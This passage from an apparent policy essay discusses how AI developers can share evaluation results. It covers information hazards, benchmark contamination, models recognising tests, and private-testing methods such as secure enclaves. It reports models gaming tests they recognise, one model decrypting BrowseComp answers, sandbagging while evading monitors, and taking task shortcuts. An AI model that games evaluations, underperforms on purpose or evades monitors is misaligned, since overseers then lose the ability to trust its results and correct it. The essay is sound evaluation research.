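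A fixed format needs a risk level to warn anyone, but including one reveals that there is a danger. The format can still hide exactly where the danger lies. This makes the exception for main findings the hardest part of the Forum's scheme to defend, because outsiders expect to see those findings and will notice if they are missing. Exceptions for details that are never public reveal much less.

A fixed format must be strict enough for the worst result, so in the example, the reports on 800 safe models leave out harmless details because the same kinds of detail could help an attacker if they appeared in the reports on the 200 dangerous models. Developers could release some of this information by publishing the less sensitive details of every evaluation after the same delay.

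### The case for openness

Secrecy can also hurt defenders. Lewis and colleagues describe two papers from 2013 that reported an apparently new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was available, but this severely limited the number of groups that could work on one. When other laboratories obtained samples, their findings contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. An AI developer could similarly overestimate or underestimate how dangerous its own model is, and the mistake may last a long time if nobody outside can examine the test.

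Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend disclosing information in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. For the toxin, this might have meant giving the sequence to laboratories that could develop an antitoxin. If an AI model is dangerous, a health agency may need to know the type of threat and the expected release date, but probably not the prompt that defeats the safeguards.

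Attackers may also already know about a weakness. According to Lewis and colleagues, this is a good reason to publish if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, since they can probably find an obvious weakness themselves, but a poor one if they are numerous and unskilled, since many would never have found even an easy one. Biology evaluations often concern unskilled attackers, so the argument is weaker where people might most want to use it. But novices may not need much help from a published report if the model is already on the market. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study from the AI company Scale, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from AI models, despite the safeguards.

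Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) makes a broader case for openness. Christiano had helped set up ARC Evals, which became METR, and wanted the evaluation group to publish more of its tasks, results and detailed accounts of what AI agents could and could not do, even if these included small improvements in how to build agents. He argued that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and that governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous capabilities. Even a cautious developer can fail if it wrongly believes its model cannot tell a test from the real world. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent.

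The main downside he considered was faster AI development. Companies may invest more if they learn that models are better than they thought, and researchers can use good tests to see what to improve. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as this downside. One of his reasons was that the people pushing hardest for progress already knew what models could do, so published results would mostly inform everyone else. Another was that useful ideas tend to appear anyway. Researchers independently discovered the benefits of step-by-step reasoning several times within two months of the release of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Such repeated discovery also weakens the case for keeping simple elicitation methods secret.

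Christiano also argued that faster progress now leaves less room for growth later. He guessed that gaining a day of progress now by improving agents would slow later progress by half a day. He thought a day of preparation was worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, so the half day of preparation gained later would roughly make up for the day lost now.

None of these figures comes from measurement, and Christiano said his post was not a complete or convincing argument. He was writing mainly about the risk of AI systems taking control from people. His ratio compares better public understanding with faster AI progress, and leaves out any help a report might give to a terrorist. His argument is a reasonable one for publishing general findings about what AI agents can do, but it gives little support for publishing virology transcripts.

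Some parts of a result are more likely to help rivals than others. Bucknall and colleagues worry about elicitation methods and numerical tests of dangerous capabilities. The tests could guide someone trying to build a model with those capabilities, while a headline finding offers much less guidance. Developers can therefore keep much of the benefit that Christiano describes by publishing their findings and sharing the most useful tests and methods only with a smaller group.

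### What a biology trial could publish

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much evaluators can disclose about a sensitive subject. The study tested whether AI helps novices with the kinds of laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

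Only 5.2% of the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, gives the success rates for each task. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%) but slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%).

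The published paper explains in detail how the researchers recruited participants and judged success, and where the models gave bad advice. The pre-registration, analysis plan and code are also public, but the participants' conversations with the models are not. The researchers could be this open because they had removed most of the hazard when they designed the trial. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms and chose unrelated materials for the different tasks, so the steps together did not form instructions for making a weapon. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security then assessed the risks of publishing and approved publication.

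The trial published more than the Frontier Model Forum's brief from a year earlier would have allowed. The brief recommends keeping the detailed methods of such studies private or within trusted networks. Yet the Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The type of study seems to be a poor guide to what evaluators can publish, and a careful choice of materials may matter more.

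Publishing the result also changed estimates of risk. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The result also gave later studies a baseline for what novices can do without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of forecasts of biological risk narrowed noticeably after respondents saw the result and one another's predictions.

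A trial that finds no significant effect is easy to publish, but Scale published a study that found a large one. On computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. This result might encourage an attacker to use AI, but it also shows developers that their safeguards matter, and the figure itself contains no instructions.

Righetti recommends running large trials about twice a year, in addition to the quicker tests that developers run for each model. If the organisers announced each trial in advance and committed to a publication date, they would find it much harder to hide an alarming result. They would also need to agree, before anyone knew the result, which details to withhold.

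### Alignment results

Alignment results are generally less hazardous to publish than capability results. If a developer reports that its model lies in 3% of test scenarios, an attacker learns little that is useful, because a tendency to lie does not help anyone make a weapon. Bucknall and colleagues similarly distinguish tests of cyber-offence, which may require sensitive information, from tests for false or biased content, which usually do not. They also think it would be less risky for geopolitical rivals to work together on evaluating the systems that monitor AI than on evaluating the models directly.

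The exceptions are mostly specific weaknesses. An assessment of defences against misaligned AI found the setting, described in the first section, that hid an agent's traffic from Anthropic's monitoring, but a human intruder could have exploited it too. If evaluators find wording that reliably makes a model ignore its developer's rules, that wording is both an alignment result and a way round the safeguards. Developers should treat such details like any other vulnerability and restrict them until they have a fix.

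Alignment results may also reach AI systems themselves through training data. A model trained on detailed test scenarios may learn to recognise them as tests. Publishing only the rate of bad behaviour poses much less of this risk.

Security is a weak reason to withhold most other alignment findings. Bostrom's typology of information hazards also includes embarrassment hazards, which may explain more of a developer's reluctance to publish examples of its model lying or breaking rules.

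## How shared tests lose their value

Withholding parts of a result preserves test items as well as keeping information from attackers. Test items are rival, as the first section explained, because they stop working once models have trained on them.

Anyone can copy a file of test questions for free, and the copy is as good as the original, but the test can still become less useful as a measure. A developer uses the score to estimate how its model would do on the thousands of similar tasks that are not in the file. The score is no longer a good estimate once the model has memorised the answers, practised for the test or learned to recognise it.

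This rivalry can cancel most of the savings from sharing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs $600,000 to write and works until one of its holders leaks it, and that each holder has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year. A single holder can expect the test to last 50 years, which works out to $12,000 a year. Thirty holders can expect it to last a little over two years, so each pays about $9,100 a year. Sharing therefore cuts each holder's annual cost by 24%, compared with 97% if the test still lasted 50 years.

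Few AI tests last long enough for leaks to matter this much. If models outgrow the test after two years, a lone holder pays about $300,000 a year, while thirty holders pay about $13,000 each, even after allowing for leaks, so sharing is clearly worthwhile. The bigger danger is a leak that nobody notices, because members keep making decisions with a test that no longer works.

### Memorised answers and practised tasks

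A test is spoiled most directly when its items enter training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, which makes them difficult to keep out of training data. Even a restricted benchmark can reach a model indirectly, for instance through training on the output of another model that was exposed to it.

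The effect on the score is easy to calculate. Let c be the share of items whose answers the model has memorised. Let p be its true ability, meaning the share of fresh items of the same kind that it would answer correctly. The model gets all the memorised items right and a share p of the rest:

score = c + (1 − c) × p

A model with 40% ability that has memorised 30% of the items scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58%.

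| True ability | Score with 10% memorised | Score with 30% memorised | Score with 50% memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 44% | 60% |
| 40% | 46% | 58% | 70% |
| 60% | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| 80% | 82% | 86% | 90% |

Memorisation raises the scores of weak models most, so it also hides differences between models. If two models would score 40% and 80% on a clean test, but both have memorised 30% of the questions, the gap between them narrows from 40 points to 28. In the invented biology test, a model that would score 45% without memorisation would cross the developer's 60% threshold after memorising 14 of the 48 questions.

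The formula assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the rest. The model in the first example would still have scored 40% if it had memorised only questions it could already answer, and would have scored 70% if it had memorised only questions it would otherwise have failed.

Developers can also inflate a score without using any test items. Once a test becomes a standard measure, they have a reason to train on tasks that resemble it in format, subject and difficulty. Part of the gain is real. If practice makes a model better at troubleshooting virology experiments, a higher score on a virology test is a correct warning. But the model may also learn habits that help only with the test's format, which would raise its score by more than its ability improved.

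Practising for a test can be hard to distinguish from cheating on it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, cites experiments in which masked, altered or noisy copies of test items raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same field. A developer that removes only exact copies of a test from its training data may therefore still get an inflated score.

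### Choosing models by the same score

A test can lose its value even if nobody outside the evaluation team ever sees a question. This can happen when a developer tests many versions of a model during training and keeps the one that does best, since it needs only the scores to choose.

On a test of 100 questions, a model version with 50% ability will usually score a little above or below 50% by luck. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If a developer tests 20 equally able versions with independent errors, the highest score will average about 1.87 standard deviations, or 9 points, above 50%. A developer who reports only that score would report about 59% for a model that would average 50% on fresh questions.

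Versions of the same model tend to fail the same questions, so their errors are not independent. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the expected gain falls to between 6 and 7 points. Quadrupling the number of questions would also halve the gain. On a 48-question test like the one in the biology example, the best of 20 versions would gain more than 13 points if errors were independent.

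This bias mainly affects the developer that made the choice, whereas a leaked question can affect everyone's models. But it can also mislead other members of a sharing club, who may compare the inflated score with their own or copy a training method that seemed to work only by luck. Outsiders can rarely correct for the bias, because a developer normally reports only the score of the model it releases, not those of the other 19.

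### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed the faulty ones. Each problem comes from a real bug that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests. The benchmark had a safety purpose as well as a commercial one. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that OpenAI used such tasks to judge how well a model could act autonomously, one of the risks its safety policy tracked.

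OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the hidden tests rejected correct repairs. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.

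These faults affected about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other problems would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Most further progress would therefore have had to come from problems that a model could hardly solve without inside knowledge.

Some models had been trained on information that helped them pass the tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. Contamination could therefore have produced a gain of that size, though this does not show that it produced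 the whole gain.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. For each problem, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the hidden tests, and had it prompt three other models over 15 turns. OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a short piece of its description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem from its ID number alone.

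The audit is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. It doesn't provide a value for c, so nobody can use the formula to correct the old scores. Keeping the benchmark file secret would not have prevented the problem, because the faults and their repairs were already in public code that many developers use for training.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its checks had found less contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the 731 public tasks in eight months. A second audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, this time because of the faulty tasks rather than contamination. Some hidden tests were too strict and others let incomplete fixes pass, so the faults could raise or lower a score. Clubs that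 plan to share a test for years should probably budget for repairing and replacing it as well as for keeping it secret.

### How evaluators look for contamination

A canary string is a long random code that the owner of a test puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, it was probably trained on at least one of the files. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canary strings and that test owners protect their files with passwords. But the string doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it, and a model's failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the test.

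Evaluators who have the training data can search it for long runs of words that also occur in the test, but they usually don't have it because companies keep it secret. Simple matching also misses many test items that have been altered. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) distinguishes exact copies from superficially altered ones, such as paraphrases. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) examines how translation can hide test items.

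Researchers who lack a model's training data can examine its output. A model often gives unusually high probability to the exact wording of a passage it has trained on. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested methods that look for such signs under realistic conditions, on models that had been through several stages of training. Some tasks involved small amounts of reference data, and specialised training sets for medical questions and for Polish. In another, the methods had to work out which part of a benchmark the OLMo 2 models had trained on, and none could do so reliably. The study concludes that open records of training data are the most reliable basis for claims that a test is uncontaminated, and that statistical checks can only supplement them. In a sharing club, a member's records of what it trained on may therefore be worth as much as its scores.

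Rephrasing the questions offers a way to estimate c. If a model scores 58% on the original items and 40% on rephrased ones, and the rephrased score reflects its true ability, then

c = (0.58 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 30%

The second assumption is the weak one. A model that has learned the answer, and not just the wording, may do equally well on both versions, which would make the estimate zero even though the model has seen the whole test. Rephrasing can also accidentally make a question harder or easier.

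A parallel test avoids some of these problems. Evaluators write new items of the same kind, preferably about events after the model's training data ends, and compare the scores. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws might have affected such results, so it built a new version of the test from flaws of the previous three months.

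A fresh test has to be as difficult as the old one and long enough to give a clear answer. On a pair of 48-question tests, scores would have to differ by about 20 points before luck became an unlikely explanation, so the 18 points of inflation in the example could go unnoticed. The new items also start to lose their value as soon as evaluators use them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that all of them may find contamination that has already happened but can't certify that a test will stay clean.

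### Models that recognise the test

A model can learn from published test scenarios to recognise when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. For instance, it may learn that evaluators often leave a password in plain view, or have a fictional company announce plans to replace its AI system.

Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested in several ways, and the resulting figures are not comparable. The simplest is to count how often the model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Another way is to ask the model directly. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which *EvalDetectBench* summarises, did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine models scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing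 and 1 is perfect separation of tests from real use. On transcripts of AI agents at work, scores reached 0.95.

Researchers can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. The classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones to some degree in all six, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

Most recent reports suggest that evaluation awareness is rising. In the November 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn described an increase from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works, later tested GPT-6 Astra and, according to the trade news site Forkast, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness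 as a limit on what its alignment results can show. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the card for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Chinese models seem to be following the same trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no awareness to nearly the US level within months.

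Anthropic uses a stricter measure for its Claude models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examines each transcript, and a judge decides whether awareness of the test influenced an actual choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% can't tell whether to trust the alignment results less, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

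It is less clear how much of this awareness comes from published material. Larger models are generally better at recognising tests, and many test scenarios are unconvincing. If these are the main causes, keeping transcripts secret will not help much. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes that developers filter descriptions of particular evaluations and monitoring systems out of the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam says the post relies mostly on intuition and conceptual arguments, with experiments still under way. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also lists limiting models' exposure to such information as a possible remedy, alongside more realistic tests.

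In at least one case, a model clearly exploited public information. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised the test and decrypted the answers. The page also warns that answers leak through papers, blog posts and comments on code, where a model can find them during the test. Filtering these answers out of the training data would not stop a model from looking them up.

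### When a worn-out test exaggerates danger or safety

Memorisation and practice usually raise a model's score on a capability test, so if the capability is dangerous, the model looks more dangerous than it is. In alignment tests and tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, safe responses earn good scores, so memorisation and practice make the model look safer than it is.

The formula also works with safe behaviour in place of correct answers. Suppose a model would comply with 10% of fresh harmful requests, but has learned to refuse 70% of the requests in the test. If it complies with 10% of the rest, it will comply with only 3% of the test overall. Choosing the version of a model with the best result has a similar effect. If 20 versions each lie in 10% of situations, and the developer tries each in 100 scenarios, the version with the best result will on average lie in only about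 5 of them, assuming the errors are independent.

A compromised test can still support some conclusions. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring even if the model has memorised part of the test, and bad behaviour on an alignment test is still a warning if the model has practised for it. Evaluators need a fresh test mainly to confirm a high capability score or a clean alignment record.

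Exaggerating a model's danger can delay a useful product, and repeated false alarms may lead people to ignore a real one, but exaggerating its safety can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back. Developers therefore have a particularly strong reason to keep alignment scenarios away from models, even though most of these scenarios would not help an attacker. OpenAI took a similar precaution when testing GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Automated attackers wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that had not helped produce the training data. A much lower refusal rate on that half would have suggested that the model had learned to resist only familiar attacks.

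There are exceptions on the capability side. A developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards could choose the version with the lowest danger score, which would hide danger. A model that recognises a test could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes this as one of two ways a model can appear less dangerous during testing; the other is to act more cooperatively than it otherwise would. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when instructed to evade the company's monitors. This does not show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it makes a low score less reassuring.

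Some evidence supports the expectation that models behave better when they recognise an alignment test. Hobbhahn reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The figure fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the figure only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

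Safety tests can also make models look less safe than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* (Abdelnabi and Salem) suggests one possible reason: a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

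A model's belief about the purpose of a test may explain much of the disagreement. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in the open model Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the situation as a test of ability than as a test of safety. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also mentioned what the benchmark measured, in addition to announcing a test.

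If this explanation is right, a paper that accurately describes an alignment test could reduce the test's value more than one that only reveals the test exists. Models that learned the test's purpose from the paper would tend to do better on it without necessarily behaving better elsewhere. Evaluators could check for this by comparing test results with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but they would need production data that usually only the developer has.

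## Ways to share a test without revealing its questions

Leaks shorten the time a test stays useful, so a sharing club works better if its members can learn how models score without all of them having the questions. Evaluators can do this in several ways, which they often combine.

| Design | Who sees the questions | Who holds the model | Who learns the score | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
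| Neutral host | The host, and usually the developer's servers | Usually the developer | The host, and anyone it tells | Everyone has to trust the host, and the host has to trust the developer |
| Public sample beside a private set | Everyone sees the sample; the host sees the rest | Usually the developer | Usually everyone | Developers can practise on the format |
| Rotation | The host, until it retires a question | Usually the developer | Usually everyone | Someone has to keep writing new questions |
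| Secure computing | Only the evaluator | Only the developer | Whoever both sides agree on | Both have to trust the chip and the software |
| Shared tools, local questions | Each evaluator sees its own | Usually the developer | Each evaluator, which may pass it on | Scores are hard to compare |

### Neutral hosts and public samples

*TRUCE* (2024) describes a set of designs for private testing. In one, a trusted third party runs the test on a computer that holds both the questions and the model. This works if the developer is willing to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but developers guard these closely. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in order to protect a test.

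Most hosts therefore send their questions to the developer's servers, where they arrive as readable text. Some developers promise to delete them immediately. The questions in *M-GATE* (2026), a private test of grammar and translation, must go to some companies under their ordinary terms, because not all companies offer better terms. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) concludes that current arrangements are particularly bad at protecting evaluators' secrets.

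A host can publish a few examples that show outsiders the test's format and difficulty without revealing any live questions. *M-GATE* releases ten to twenty grammar questions per language that its makers wrote but never used for scoring. However, Cruz and Aji (2026) point out in *LLM Olympiad* that developers can still tune their models to the kind of task the examples show.

### The FrontierMath dispute

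FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rival models solved about 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the test but did not explain what OpenAI had received in return.

After contributors and researchers complained, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to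 tell them this.

A verbal agreement kept the FrontierMath problems out of OpenAI's training data, as Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Besiroglu also mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI could not see. But bruce, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that this set did not exist yet. Epoch AI was still finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.

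The arrangement failed as a club by giving one of the companies under test access to the questions and leaving everyone else unable to take this into account when they read the score. It failed whether or not OpenAI gained an unfair advantage, and the evidence that it did is weak. When Epoch AI ran its own test of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more computing power, better supporting software or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of 290.

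The held-out problems later allowed a more direct check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 held-out ones. On the hardest tier, it solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, the gap in the main set would have had to reach about 15 points to rule out luck as a likely explanation, so the check could have missed a moderate advantage, and settling this kind of dispute requires a large held-out set.

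### How many new questions a test needs

Even a careful host exposes some questions over time. If each use of a test exposes 5% of the questions that are still secret, 0.95^12, or 54%, remain secret after 12 uses. A club that tests a model every month would therefore expose almost half the test within a year.

To hold quality steady, the host has to add as many clean questions as each use spoils. Let N be the number of questions, c the share that should be clean before each use, and e the share of clean questions that a use exposes. Then

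new questions per use = e × c × N

To keep 90% of a 500-question test unleaked, the host needs 0.05 × 0.9 × 500 = 22.5 new questions per use, or 270 a year. This assumes that the host knows which questions have leaked and replaces exactly those. Usually it doesn't know, so it has to discard many unleaked questions along with the leaked ones.

One option is to retire the oldest questions. If each question serves for k uses, the clean share of the whole test is the average over questions of every age:

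clean share = (1 − 0.95^k) / (0.05 × k)

This comes to about 90% when k is 5, so the host has to replace a fifth of the test every time. Replacing questions at random is even worse, because some of the new questions will replace others that are nearly new. The costs below assume an invented price of $1,000 per question.

| Questions the host replaces | New questions per use | New questions per year | Cost per year |
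|---|---|---|---|
| Those it knows have leaked | 22.5 | 270 | $270,000 |
| The oldest | 100 | 1,200 | $1.2 million |
| A random selection | 155 | 1,860 | $1.9 million |

This host would save about $930,000 a year if it knew which questions had leaked, compared with retiring the oldest ones. It also has to make the new questions as difficult as the old ones, or it can't tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing a fixed fraction of questions in every round, publishing most retired questions for research, and adjusting scores so that results from different rounds remain comparable.

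Software can sometimes write the new questions. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a test that its makers rebuild from the last six months of research papers. A program cuts the papers into fragments, and the model must then put them in order, fill in gaps or predict what comes next. This method is cheap, but experts would have to write a good test of whether a model can help with difficult laboratory work.

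Someone has to pay them, and each member of a club would prefer that another member did. The club could charge each member for the questions that its tests use up, which in the example would be $100,000 per use if the host retires the oldest. This is the normal way to price a good that wears out, but it would lead developers to run safety tests less often, and those who expected bad results would have the least reason to pay. A flat annual fee or public funding avoids this problem.

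Funding from AI developers can be acceptable if it gives them no rights over the questions. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished mathematics, has received unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with foundation grants. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors also had to promise not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. Cruz and Aji suggest rewarding question writers partly with recognition, by crediting them publicly and later releasing the questions as a citable work.

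### Secure computing

Secure computing aims to let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Most recent trials use an enclave, a protected environment in which the chip encrypts its working memory so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code.

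Both sides first agree on the software and check that the signed hash matches it. The developer then sends the model into the enclave, the evaluator sends in the questions, and each approves the other's code. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whichever side they chose, and shuts down.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and UK AISI tried this in 2024 with harmless stand-ins. The model was GPT-2, which is public, and the test was five rows of a biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

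The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues gave the technical details in November. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

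According to OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed. The technical paper describes the procedure but gives no scores for Gemini, so it provides evidence that the method can run but little evidence about the model's safety.

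The protection was also weaker than intended. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer work together to break it. Here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The evaluators therefore had to put considerable trust in the company they were hiding their questions from. AVERI also could not inspect all of Google's code. The plan was for any hidden code to use only approved functions that cannot send data out, but rewriting Gemini's software this way would have taken too much work, and AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation.

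Trask and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect larger models to need clusters of many protected chips. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. An independent cloud provider would remove one of the conflicts of interest, but the evaluator would still depend on the chip's maker. *Attestable Audits* (2025), another proposal for running safety tests in protected hardware, also recognises this dependence.

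If enclaves work well, they could greatly reduce the number of questions the host has to replace. In the earlier example, cutting exposure from 5% to 0.5% per use would let the host keep each question for 43 uses instead of 5, so it would need about 12 new questions per use instead of 100. But an enclave does not stop a model from detecting that it is being tested, and a developer that never sees the dangerous answers will find it harder to prevent them. The evaluator might need to send the developer a description of the failures, which would reveal something about the questions.

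Interest has spread beyond Google. In March, NIST announced a research agreement under which the US testing centre will study such methods with OpenMined (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). In medicine, where patient records must be kept secret, Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that AI models can now be evaluated on hospitals' data without exposing the data or the models' code.

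Cryptography can also help a developer convince outsiders that a score is real. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone has done a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. A developer could publish a hash of a private test and prove that each new model scored higher on it. But the proof would be sound even if the test were worthless, so someone outside the company would still need to examine the questions.

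### Shared tools and local questions

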